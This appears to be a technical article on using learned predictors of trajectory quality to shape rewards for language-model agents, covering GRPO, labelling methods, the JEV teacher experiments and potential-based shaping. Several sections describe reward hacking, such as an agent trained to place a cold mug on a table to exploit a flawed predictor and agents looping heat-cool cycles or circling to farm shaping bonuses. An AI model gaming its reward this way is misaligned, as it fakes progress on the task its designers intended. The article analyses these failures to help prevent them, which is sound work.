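# Training an agent on a learned predictor of trajectory quality: how the reward is built and how over-optimisation is limited

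## What a trajectory-quality predictor is and how an agent can exploit it

A trajectory-quality predictor is a learned model that estimates, from what an agent has done so far on a task, how well the attempt will turn out. Engineers use such models in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. Agents built on large language models now take on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, and the reward often arrives only at the end, when a program checks the result. A predictor can supply feedback after every step. But part of the reward then comes from an estimate, and training pushes the agent toward whatever raises that estimate, including behaviour that does not help with the task.

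### Task, policy and reward

One example is a household agent that must heat a mug and then put it on a table. The task is close to the "heat and place" jobs in *ALFWorld* (2020), a text-based simulator of household rooms by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues. The agent reads a short description of what is in front of it and answers with a command, such as going to the countertop or opening a cabinet. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists the steps as finding an object of the right type, picking it up, going to the microwave, heating it, finding the destination and putting it down. In the formal goal that *NeSyPr* (2025) gives for a heating task, the same object must be both hot and in the target receptacle at the end. The agent therefore fails if it puts a cold mug on the table or is still holding the hot one. The simulator gives no partial credit, as *PACE* (2026)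 notes, and a command that it does not accept still uses up a step.

The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and the situation is a text containing the instruction and everything the agent has done and seen. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, and a prefix is the part up to some step. The true task reward measures what the designers want, for example 1 for a hot mug on the table and 0 for anything else. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts π to raise the expected return. When only the last step earns a reward, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the expected return reduces to the expected outcome. For a pass-or-fail task, the expected outcome is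 the probability of success.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Under such a reward, every step of a failed attempt has a return of zero. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, this means that useful progress can't be distinguished from mistakes within that attempt. An agent that found the mug, heated it and ran out of steps on the way to the table gets the same return as one that repeatedly opened and closed a drawer.

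The effect is easy to compute for group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a training method that *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper and that most recent agent training uses, according to Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*. The policy makes G attempts at the same task. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the average of its group:

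Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, m is the mean reward of the group, s is the group's standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the actions in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

Suppose one of eight attempts at the mug task succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38, including both the near miss and the drawer-opener. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

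Such all-fail groups are normal on a hard task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Another 28% of groups contain exactly one success, and only about 6% contain more. At p = 0.01, the share of all-fail groups rises to 92%. A training team can discard these groups and sample new ones, but Hu and colleagues object that on long tasks this throws away most of the batch, mainly at the start of training, when the policy is weakest and most needs the signal.

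### The predictor as a teacher

A predictor fills the gap by scoring prefixes. Its score, Φ, lies between 0 and 1. The idea is older than language-model agents: Google's *Recursive Classification* (2021) described a "future success classifier" that takes the current state of the world and the agent's action and predicts whether the agent will go on to solve the task. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, adapt this to language-model agents. They train a model to estimate

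Q(s, a) = the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on with its current policy.

If the agent stands at the microwave with a cold mug and completes the job from there in 3 out of 10 continuations, the right score is 0.3. The advantage of an action is how much it raises the expected final reward.

Other predictors estimate how much of the task is complete. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the target score is t/T at step t of an expert's T-step attempt and 0 at every step of a random policy's attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in robotics, describes progress as harder to estimate than success because the model must determine which evidence matters and how much progress it represents.

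Predictors have uses besides teaching. They can pick the best of several attempts or steer a search. The one in *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts the final outcome from a partial trajectory, which allows the training system to stop unpromising attempts early and fill in the predicted reward. A predictor that teaches adds a second term to the reward:

training reward = true task reward + λ × teacher signal

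The designer computes the teacher signal from the predictor's scores and weights it by λ. *Event2Reward* (2026) applies the formula to robots: a frozen predictor estimates progress, and a weighted difference between successive estimates is added to the environment's own reward at each step. Hu and colleagues reward a whole attempt with 1 for a pass plus 0.25 times the Φ of the final state. Their Φ comes from a hidden answer key, not a learned model, so their result indicates what this kind of reward can do when the score is sound. Their 9-billion-parameter model started with an average score of 0.25 on a set of computing and mathematics tasks. Training on pass-or-fail reward alone left that average unchanged, while training with the progress term as well raised it modestly, to 0.29.

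### The cold mug

A learned predictor can't check an attempt against a list of goal conditions. Suppose the task is to put a hot mug on a table, and the predictor has seen many successful attempts, nearly all of which end with a mug on a table. If it has learned to rely much more on the mug's position than on its temperature, it will give a high score to a cold mug already on the table. Even a hand-written measure can reward the right position regardless of temperature. Shridhar and colleagues report a partial-credit metric alongside plain success. Under this metric, an agent told to put a hot potato on the countertop satisfies a third of the goal conditions by putting any potato there, even a cold one.

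The table shows the GRPO calculation for four failed attempts, with λ = 0.25 and the final score as the teacher signal. The scores are invented for illustration.

| How the attempt ended | Φ, sound predictor | Advantage | Φ, flawed predictor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug never found | 0.1 | −1.07 | 0.1 | −1.30 |
| Cold mug in hand | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.3 | −0.56 |
| Cold mug on the table | 0.2 | −0.53 | 0.8 | +1.30 |
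| Hot mug in hand | 0.6 | +1.60 | 0.6 | +0.56 |

With the sound predictor, a group of attempts that would otherwise have given no training signal now favours the attempt that heated the mug. One wrong score is enough to make the update reinforce skipping the microwave most strongly. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the predictor for this to happen. Attempts that end with a cold mug on the table score well, so the update makes them more common in the next batch.

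The true task reward does not always prevent this, even though a completed task always gets more reward than a failed one, because a weak policy rarely completes the task. With λ = 0.25, a success gets up to 1.25 and putting the cold mug straight on the table gets only 0.20, but the policy can get that 0.20 every time. If it instead tries to heat the mug, succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise ends with a cold mug in hand, its average training reward is 0.05 × 1.25 + 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.13. In this example, trying to heat the mug gives the higher average reward only once the policy succeeds in about 11% of its attempts.

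### Over-optimisation and ordinary error

Moving from the first behaviour to the second raises the average predictor score from about 0.34 to 0.80 and lowers the success rate from 5% to zero. This is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where the true task reward starts to fall as the predictor score rises. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against learned stand-ins for a reference reward and found that the reference reward rose at first and later fell. They connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

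*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea into a test for a single policy update. The update counts as reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting a flawed reward, if it raises the expected return under the training reward but lowers it under the intended one. The mug example meets both conditions. Applying the test requires measuring the two returns separately, since a plot of the training reward alone would show the cold-mug agent improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

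Every learned model is wrong on some inputs. This ordinary error differs from exploitation, in which training pushes a policy toward inputs where the predictor fails. Shen and colleagues measured ordinary error on a fixed collection of trajectories, using a scale where 0 means perfect correlation with real progress and about 0.71 means none. A predictor they trained only on household tasks had an error of 0.212 on household tasks and 0.542 on simulated science experiments, which is a serious loss of accuracy.

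Training the agent changes which inputs the predictor receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of learning from human judgements, notes that a reward model may fit its data well and still offer no guarantee once a policy optimises against it. Training pushes the agent toward reachable situations that the predictor overestimates, so a mistake that affected one trajectory in a thousand can come to affect most of them. Pan and colleagues add that the policy keeps moving into situations further from the predictor's training data, where the predictor has to extrapolate. Underestimates also do harm by discouraging useful steps, but they do not attract the policy. Average accuracy on old trajectories is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is to train an agent on the predictor.

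Over-optimisation can occur even when a predictor is used only to select among an agent's attempts, not to train it. Xi and colleagues used several predictors to guide a search on WebShop, a simulated online shop, keeping the highest-scoring partial attempts at each step. With a predictor trained to judge whole attempts by their outcome, and a small 0.5-billion-parameter agent, success fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search grew from 2 attempts with 2 continuations each to 8 with 8. With their own step-level predictor, success rose from 30.5% to 62.5% over the same range. They suggest that false positives or reward hacking may explain why results with the weaker predictors stall or decline with more sampling. Some of the drop may instead occur because a predictor of whole attempts is poorly suited to scoring unfinished ones.

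A perfectly accurate score can also be a bad training target. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded household agents for correctly predicting what they would observe next, with a program checking each prediction. In the runs that collapsed, prediction accuracy rose to 1.0 and task success fell to 0. Wang attributes the collapse to an interaction with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the rewarded score was not an estimate of trajectory quality, so the case does not show how often learned predictors fail this way.

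### What a designer has to decide

The choices come in a fixed order, because each one limits those after it.

1. What to predict. The score can stand for the chance that the current policy will finish, or for the share of the work already complete. A policy that heats the mug reliably but hardly ever finds the table gets a high score on one reading and a low score on the other.
2. How to pay for it. The reward can follow the score itself or the change in score, over one step or several. One way of paying for the change, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy as it was.
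3. How far to trust it. The predictor learned from the trajectories of some earlier policy, and the designer has to settle how far the new policy may move from that one before the scores stop meaning much.
4. What weight to give it. If λ is too small the teacher signal may have no effect, and if it is too large the cold mug becomes worth having.
5. How to test it. The check has to use the true task reward, and it should include attempts that look good and fail, such as a cold mug placed neatly on the right table.

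## Training the predictor: labels, context and the question it answers

Training a predictor of success requires unfinished attempts, or prefixes, each labelled with how promising it was. The environment doesn't supply these labels, so teams get them in four main ways: they finish each prefix several times and count the successes, label every prefix with the attempt's final outcome, work backwards from examples of success, or use an existing model to rate each prefix. The choice affects both the resources needed and what the predictor's score means.

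### Finishing each prefix several times

The most direct method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to stop at a prefix, let a model continue from there N times and count the successes, K. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines two labels from this count: a soft label, which is the fraction K/N, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the agent at the microwave completes the job in 3 of 8 continuations, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

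Soft labels are noisy when N is small. If the true probability of success is q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.3 this is 0.16 with 8 continuations and 0.11 with 16. With 8 continuations, two prefixes with identical prospects get labels at least 0.25 apart about 40% of the time. To account for this noise, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a predictor to output a mean and a concentration, which together describe a range of plausible values for q. The loss is low when that range makes the observed count likely, so 6 successes out of 16 are stronger evidence than 3 out of 8. Using such predictors to pick the best of 16 solutions to visual reasoning problems raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average over ordinary training on K/N, depending on the base model. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also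 penalised solutions with many uncertain steps.

Running more continuations reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. An attempt of 30 steps has 29 unfinished prefixes, and running 8 continuations from each to the step limit takes 3,480 further steps. Hard tasks are the worst case because all eight continuations often fail, for the same reason that GRPO groups fail together. If q is 0.05, this happens 66% of the time. *ReARTeR* (2025) reports that the labels for difficult questions are often zero, so the predictor can't learn which step went wrong.

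For agents, the environment must also return to exactly the same state before each continuation. This is trivial for a written maths solution but much harder when an agent has edited files or sent a message. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The system saves a game, plays on from the save several times and checks that the same save, random seed and actions lead to the same state.

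In the Freeciv system, the game's built-in bots play the continuations from saved positions, so those labels measure how well the bots would do from there. *SCAN* (2025) makes the same point about maths, where a predictor trained on completions estimates only the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer.

That chance is also different from whether a step is correct. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for a step's value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer, from labels for its correctness. A correct step, they note, need not have a higher chance of leading to the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label by labelling 860,000 maths solutions through repeated completion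 and separately having a language model judge each step of the same solutions. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the predictor trained on completions scored 40.1 out of 100, the one trained on the model's judgements 46.5, and one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels 56.5. At picking the best of eight answers, the predictor trained on completions was slightly ahead, with 65.9% against 65.3% for the model's judgements and 64.9% for human labels, but a simple majority vote scored 66.2%.

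The completing model can recover from a wrong step or ruin a right one, so its results are a poor guide to where the errors are. But a low score for finding errors matters less if the teacher is meant to estimate the chance of success from a given position.

### Copying the outcome onto every prefix

A method that needs less compute runs each attempt once and labels every prefix with the final result. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) trained predictors this way in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* and used them to choose between partial solutions. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, the guided search solved 78.7% of problems, while the same generator solved 11% when it wrote its most likely answer.

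The individual labels are crude. Every prefix of a successful attempt gets a 1, even one that ends in a pointless detour, and a failed attempt gives a 0 even to the prefix in which the agent has just heated the mug. The method works because many attempts pass through similar positions, and the predictor averages their results. Long agent attempts are almost never identical, so the averaging depends on the model treating similar prefixes alike. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the method as more data-efficient than repeated completion but less accurate.

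### What the loss makes the score mean

Both kinds of label usually go into the cross-entropy loss. For a prefix with label y and predicted score Φ, the loss is

L = −[ y log Φ + (1 − y) log(1 − Φ) ]

Consider all the attempts in the data that pass through one prefix, and let q be the share that succeed. The average loss at that prefix is

−q log Φ − (1 − q) log(1 − Φ)

and its slope with respect to Φ is

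(Φ − q) / (Φ(1 − Φ))

The slope is negative when Φ is below q and positive when Φ is above it, so the loss is lowest at Φ = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictor therefore learns

Φ(prefix) = probability of success, given the prefix and the policy that produced the continuations.

Soft labels lead to the same result, since the loss is linear in y and K/N equals q on average. Yu and colleagues prove the equivalent for squared error. Hard labels instead train the predictor to estimate the chance of at least one success in N continuations, which is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With N = 8, it learns to give 0.94 to a prefix with a 30% chance of success and 0.34 to one with a 5% chance. Zhang and colleagues still got better results from hard labels once they had filtered out doubtful data, but they were training a model to find errors, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask whether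 success is still possible.

Φ is defined for a particular policy, so the correct score for a prefix changes as the agent learns. Suppose the policy that produced the data finishes the job from the microwave 30% of the time, and after some training the new policy finishes it 90% of the time. The correct score for the same prefix has risen from 0.3 to 0.9, but a frozen predictor will keep returning 0.3 until someone retrains it. The predictor can also score a prefix too high if the new policy has become worse at a later part of the task.

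When the training data comes from a mixture of policies, the predictor learns an average of their success rates. If the weaker and the stronger policy reach the microwave equally often in the data, the predictor learns 0.6, which is wrong for both. The designer has to choose which policy's success the predictor should estimate.

Selecting the data has a similar effect. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the team keeps equal numbers of successes and failures to make training easier. The predictor then gives a score of 0.5 to a prefix whose real chance of success is 0.1. This balancing preserves the order of the scores but changes their size, which matters when a designer adds the score to a true reward.

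### Working backwards from examples of success

The methods so far require attempts with known outcomes. Recursive classification, the method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), requires only examples of situations in which the task is already done, such as pictures of a nail in a board, and unlabelled records of the agent acting. The paper is the source of the "future success classifier" in Google's account.

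The method trains a classifier C that tells situations and actions leading to success apart from ordinary ones. They weight the two classes so that the ratio R = C/(1 − C) is itself the probability of future success, with later success counting for less. At its optimum this ratio satisfies

R(now) = (1 − γ) × P(the task is solved now) + γ × average R(next step)

where γ, a number just below 1, is the discount for each step of delay. This is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for values in reinforcement learning, with success examples in place of a reward.

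The examples of success get the label 1. For every other recorded step, the algorithm takes the classifier's ratio at the next step, w, and trains the classifier's output for the current step toward the label γw/(1 + γw), with a weight of 1 + γw. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.4, the label is 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. This corresponds to a ratio of 0.36, which is 0.9 times the ratio at the next step. Over many updates, high estimates spread backwards from the examples to the actions that lead to them. The next action in this calculation comes from the current policy, so the estimates can follow the policy as it changes, without a fresh batch of finished attempts.

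With 200 examples of success per task, the method learned simulated robot tasks, such as hammering and picking objects from a bin, on which the competing methods made no progress. It has two weaknesses as a source of scores. Examples of success alone don't determine how likely success is in a given situation, because that also depends on how often the person collecting them was in that situation and failed. The method therefore assumes that this person visited situations about as often as the agent does. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of someone who usually puts things on a shelf at eye level. A robot that mostly works near the floor would learn to treat the higher shelf as the better place, even if it is much harder for the robot to reach. They also report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated, although the resulting policies work well.

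### Asking a ready-made model

A large language model can score a prefix without extra training if it is asked whether the task will succeed. In the Freeciv experiments, this method often failed when the visible score was misleading. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of game positions in which the player with the higher score on the scoreboard went on to do worse, for instance because the other player had invested in growth. They asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra, which position would lead to the better result. The models were right on 26% to 34% of these pairs, where random guessing would get 50%, and on 77% to 82% of ordinary pairs. A warning in the prompt that visible scores can mislead barely helped. The models mostly relied on the scoreboard, much as the flawed predictor relied on the position of the mug.

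They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, one using the results of playing the games on as labels and the other using GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences. The copy trained on game results got 61.0% of the misleading pairs right. The copy trained on preferences got 39.1%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own score of 33.0%. The full version of their judge, also trained on game results, reached 77.5%. A predictor trained on another model's preferences can therefore inherit that model's mistakes, and real outcomes are the better label wherever a team can obtain them.

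Accuracy on the misleading pairs also depended on what the model was trained to do. A model trained to output the final game score directly was at chance, with 52.0% correct, while one trained to compare two positions got 68.8%.

### JEV as a teacher

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the question and the context matter when a ready-made model acts as the teacher. They used JEV, a closed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a number between 0 and 1, to score every action the agent took during training. JEV's input was the goal, the observations and the actions, without rewards or success labels.

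JEV was given either the trajectory prefix ending with the action being scored or the whole trajectory, along with one of two questions. The first was what probability the agent had of completing the task within its remaining steps if it took this action and the same policy then continued. The second was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" The instructions for the second question added that later failure does not cancel earlier progress, and that later success does not justify a detour.

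The scores entered the GRPO update as an extra term. For action t of attempt i,

Aᵢₜ = A(outcome)ᵢₜ + 0.5 × (sᵢₜ − s̄)

where A(outcome) is the ordinary GRPO advantage, s is JEV's score and s̄ is the mean score of all actions in the group of eight attempts. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so similar scores produce only small adjustments. In an all-fail group the outcome term is zero, apart from any penalty for invalid commands, and the update depends almost entirely on JEV.

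The table gives the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps, in per cent.

| What JEV saw | What JEV answered | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, heating tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (GRPO alone) | – | 72.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| Prefix | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Prefix | Did this action help? | 78.3 | 83.3 | 66.6 |
| Whole trajectory | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
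| Whole trajectory | Did this action help? | 82.9 | 89.6 | 71.4 |

A 7-billion-parameter policy also improved, completing 83.8% of the ALFWorld tasks with the best combination, against 77.6% with GRPO alone, and 73.6% of the WebShop tasks, against 66.1%. Querying JEV cost $22 to $30 per training run. JEV itself is a poor agent, completing 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of the heating tasks when it chose the actions.

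The weak result for "will the task succeed?" with the whole trajectory may be because JEV is given the end of the attempt. It then scores every action in the attempt nearly the same, so its scores mostly repeat the outcome reward. Liu and colleagues checked this on 462 recorded trajectories. With the whole trajectory visible, JEV's average score under this question was 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

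The comparison with GRPO alone is weaker than it looks because the baseline figures come from an earlier paper on GiGPO. The JEV experiments used the same division of tasks and mostly the same settings, but did not rerun the baseline. On WebShop, even the teacher that hardly distinguishes between actions on ALFWorld beats the baseline by 11.5 points, so differences between the two sets of runs may explain some of the gap. The four JEV conditions are easier to compare with each other, but each figure appears to come from one training run, evaluated three times. On ALFWorld, the spread between evaluations is about 3 points for the best combination and nearly 4 for the prefix version of "will the task succeed?", so the lead of 82.9 over 79.0 is uncertain. The gap between 82.9 and 69.3 is much larger than this spread, although a second training run could still change it.

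### Prediction and hindsight

One of the recorded attempts shows what the extra context does. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these scores for whether each action helped:

| Action | Seeing the prefix | Seeing the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
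| Take the mug back out | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

JEV made the same mistake as the flawed predictor in the cold-mug example when given only the prefix. It scored putting the cold mug away higher than heating it, and even higher than putting the hot mug away at the end. The mean score over all twelve actions of this attempt is 0.51 from the prefix and 0.62 from the whole trajectory. If these were also the group means, then under the formula, putting the cold mug away would add 0.14 to the advantage when scored from the prefix and subtract 0.01 when scored from the whole trajectory. The contribution from opening the microwave would change from −0.15 with the prefix to +0.07 with the whole trajectory.

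Seeing the whole trajectory did not fully correct the mistake. JEV still scored putting the cold mug away (0.60) above going to the microwave (0.50), although the agent had to undo the first action and needed the second.

A prediction uses only what was known at a given step, so it is available while the attempt is still running and can be tested against outcomes. Among prefixes with a score of 0.3, about 30% should go on to succeed. A score based on the whole trajectory is a hindsight judgement of an action's contribution. It can't be checked against a success rate, and the same action in the same situation can get different scores in two attempts because the agent did different things afterwards. Strictly, then, only the answer to "will the task succeed?" from the prefix estimates Φ. Even that answer did not come from fitting the current policy's results, so the cross-entropy argument does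 not guarantee that it is accurate. JEV has to infer how good the policy is from the text it is given.

These results suggest that scoring attempts in hindsight can give a better training signal, because GRPO updates the policy only after the attempts have finished. But hindsight scores can't be used to decide whether to continue an attempt.

### Replacing the outcome of a stopped attempt

*Divergent Paths* presents Precog-RM, a predictor designed to stop attempts early. A fixed text encoder turns each action and observation into a vector, and a small trained network combines these into one vector for the whole trajectory. Precog-RM can be applied to a new task without retraining, given a few finished attempts with known results. It averages the vectors of the successes and failures separately, then scores a new prefix by which average its vector is closer to.

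Precog-RM generalised fairly well to new policies. One version was trained on attempts by two language models and tested on attempts by a third. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranked the success higher about 84% of the time, compared with roughly 86% for models in its training data. It did not generalise to new kinds of task, where it did no better than an untrained network.

During GRPO training, the system stops an attempt and assigns it the predicted reward once the predicted probability of success rises above a threshold or falls below one minus that threshold, for example above 0.8 or below 0.2. In an experiment on customer-service tasks for a shop, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training and 35.0% after ordinary GRPO. With a threshold of 0.8 and a set of finished attempts collected in advance from another model, early stopping cut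 computation by 47%, and the trained model solved 31.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 cut computation by 63%, but success fell to 28.3%, so the model improved only about half as much as it did with ordinary GRPO. In the most cautious version, a quarter of the attempts in each group always ran to the end. This version cut computation by 10% and reached 35.6%, which is within run-to-run variation of the ordinary GRPO result.

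JEV's scores are added to the true task reward, whereas a prediction from Precog-RM replaces that reward for every attempt the system stops. If Precog-RM wrongly predicts success, the policy receives full reward for an attempt that would have failed, and no real result later corrects the error. Precog-RM also learned from equal numbers of successes and failures, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of success for a policy that succeeds a third of the time. In tests on recorded attempts from two benchmarks, a threshold of 0.8 gave correct predictions for 74% and 77% of the stopped attempts. At that accuracy, about a quarter of the replacement rewards would be wrong, so the attempts that always run to the end are an important safeguard.

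## Rewarding the score or the change in the score

Once a predictor can score every prefix, the designer has to turn the scores into reward. The simplest rule gives the agent the current score as its reward after every step. An alternative is to use the progress difference as the reward, which is the score after a step minus the score before it. Both rules reward actions that lead to high-scoring situations, but the total reward differs widely between them for attempts that stall, go in circles or run long.

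### Totals over a whole attempt

Let Φ₀ be the score before the first action and Φ_T the score after the last of T actions. Paying the score at every step gives a total of

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_T

No term is negative, so a longer attempt never earns less and usually earns more. An agent holding the hot mug at a score of 0.6 earns another 0.6 for every step it does nothing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer attempts or delay the end of the task.

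Paying the progress difference gives

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

When the changes in score are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the last score minus the first. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the total stays between −1 and 1 however long the attempt is.

The difference matters most when the agent can undo its own work. Suppose it holds the cold mug (score 0.3), heats it (0.6) and then cools it again in the fridge (0.3). The progress differences are +0.3 and −0.3, so the cycle gives no net reward. If the designer rewarded rises and ignored falls to avoid discouraging the agent, every cycle would give a reward of 0.3, and the agent could repeat it without limit.

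The table compares the rules on four attempts that begin with the cold mug in hand. The scores come from the flawed predictor in the cold-mug example, with 1.0 for a completed task. Each action counts as one step, and the totals leave out the true task reward and the weight λ.

| Attempt | Steps | Score at every step | Rises only | Difference | Difference, with the final score set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
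| Heat the mug and put it on the table | 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Put the cold mug on the table and stop | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Heat the mug and hold it | 20 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Heat and cool the mug ten times | 20 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

With λ = 0.25, an agent that receives the score at every step earns 1 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.4 for completing the task in two steps and 3.0 for holding the hot mug for 20 steps. If the agent receives only the increases in the score, it earns 1.175 for completing the task and 1.2 for sixteen cycles of heating and cooling.

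### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

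Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move raises its reward to +2, while a backward move still gets −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time, and an agent with no time limit can repeat this to collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. The fix is to give the positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and replace the bonus with the change in value on each move. A backward move then gets −4, and going forward and back totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

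### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. Let Φ be any function of the situation, which they call a potential, and add to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for each step of delay. Every policy that is optimal with the added term is then optimal without it, and the reverse. This is potential-based shaping.

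The proof is short for attempts that end after a finite number of steps and have no discount, so that γ = 1. Let G be the sum of the true task rewards in an attempt. Adding the shaping terms gives a new return

G′ = G + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

by telescoping. Now set the potential of every final situation to zero, whether the attempt succeeded, failed or ran out of steps. This leaves

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions do not affect the starting situation, so every policy loses the same amount on average, the average of Φ(s₀). The policy with the highest average G therefore also has the highest average G′. In the last column of the table, all four attempts lose 0.3, and they differ only in the true task reward.

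The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. The flawed predictor adds 0.5 to the reward when the cold mug reaches the table, but the final step subtracts the full 0.8. The weight λ makes no difference either, because λΦ is also a function of the situation. The shift is equal for all policies, so the result applies to every policy and not only the best one, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains.

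The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) matters when the agent discounts later rewards. If the agent discounts by 0.99 per step but the reward is the plain difference in Φ, heating the mug earns 0.3 now and cooling it one step later loses only 0.297. Each cycle of heating and cooling then yields a small net gain of 0.003, so the agent is rewarded for repeating it.

### What shaping can still teach

If shaping changes no policy's rank, its benefit must come from when the reward arrives. If Φ is the current policy's probability of success, the average change in Φ after an action is that action's advantage, and the agent gets this information immediately. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is a situation's value under the best policy, which makes learning easy because the expected future reward is then zero everywhere.

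A poor potential does not change the optimal policy, but it can slow learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that explains why. For a learner that keeps a table of values, adding shaping is equivalent to initialising the table with Φ. A good predictor therefore gives the learner a head start, but the learner has to correct a bad predictor's errors through experience.

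Teams can learn the potential from recorded attempts, but ordinary value estimates are biased when the recorded agent had information that the new agent lacks, such as the angle of a hopping robot's thigh joint. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) instead learned an upper bound on the best achievable value from such data and used it as the potential. This gave better results than no shaping or shaping with the ordinary estimates.

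Potential-based shaping adds no training signal in basic GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same situation, so their properly shaped totals all contain the same −Φ(s₀), which is removed when the group mean is subtracted. A group in which every attempt fails therefore still gives no training signal. To benefit from shaping, the training method has to credit individual steps, for example by crediting a change in score only to recent actions. Keeping the final score in the total would also separate failed attempts, but it gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

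### What breaks the guarantee

The easiest way to violate the conditions is to keep the final score, because the plain progress difference does so by default. The return is then G + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which gives the agent a reason to finish in situations that the predictor overrates. *PhysEDA* (2026), a framework for chip-design problems, includes a version of the proof that keeps the Φ(s_T) term. The proof shows that two attempts receive the same correction if they share both their start and their end. In chip placement, the correction depends on the final layout, which the agent chooses, so the guarantee does not extend to a choice between different layouts.

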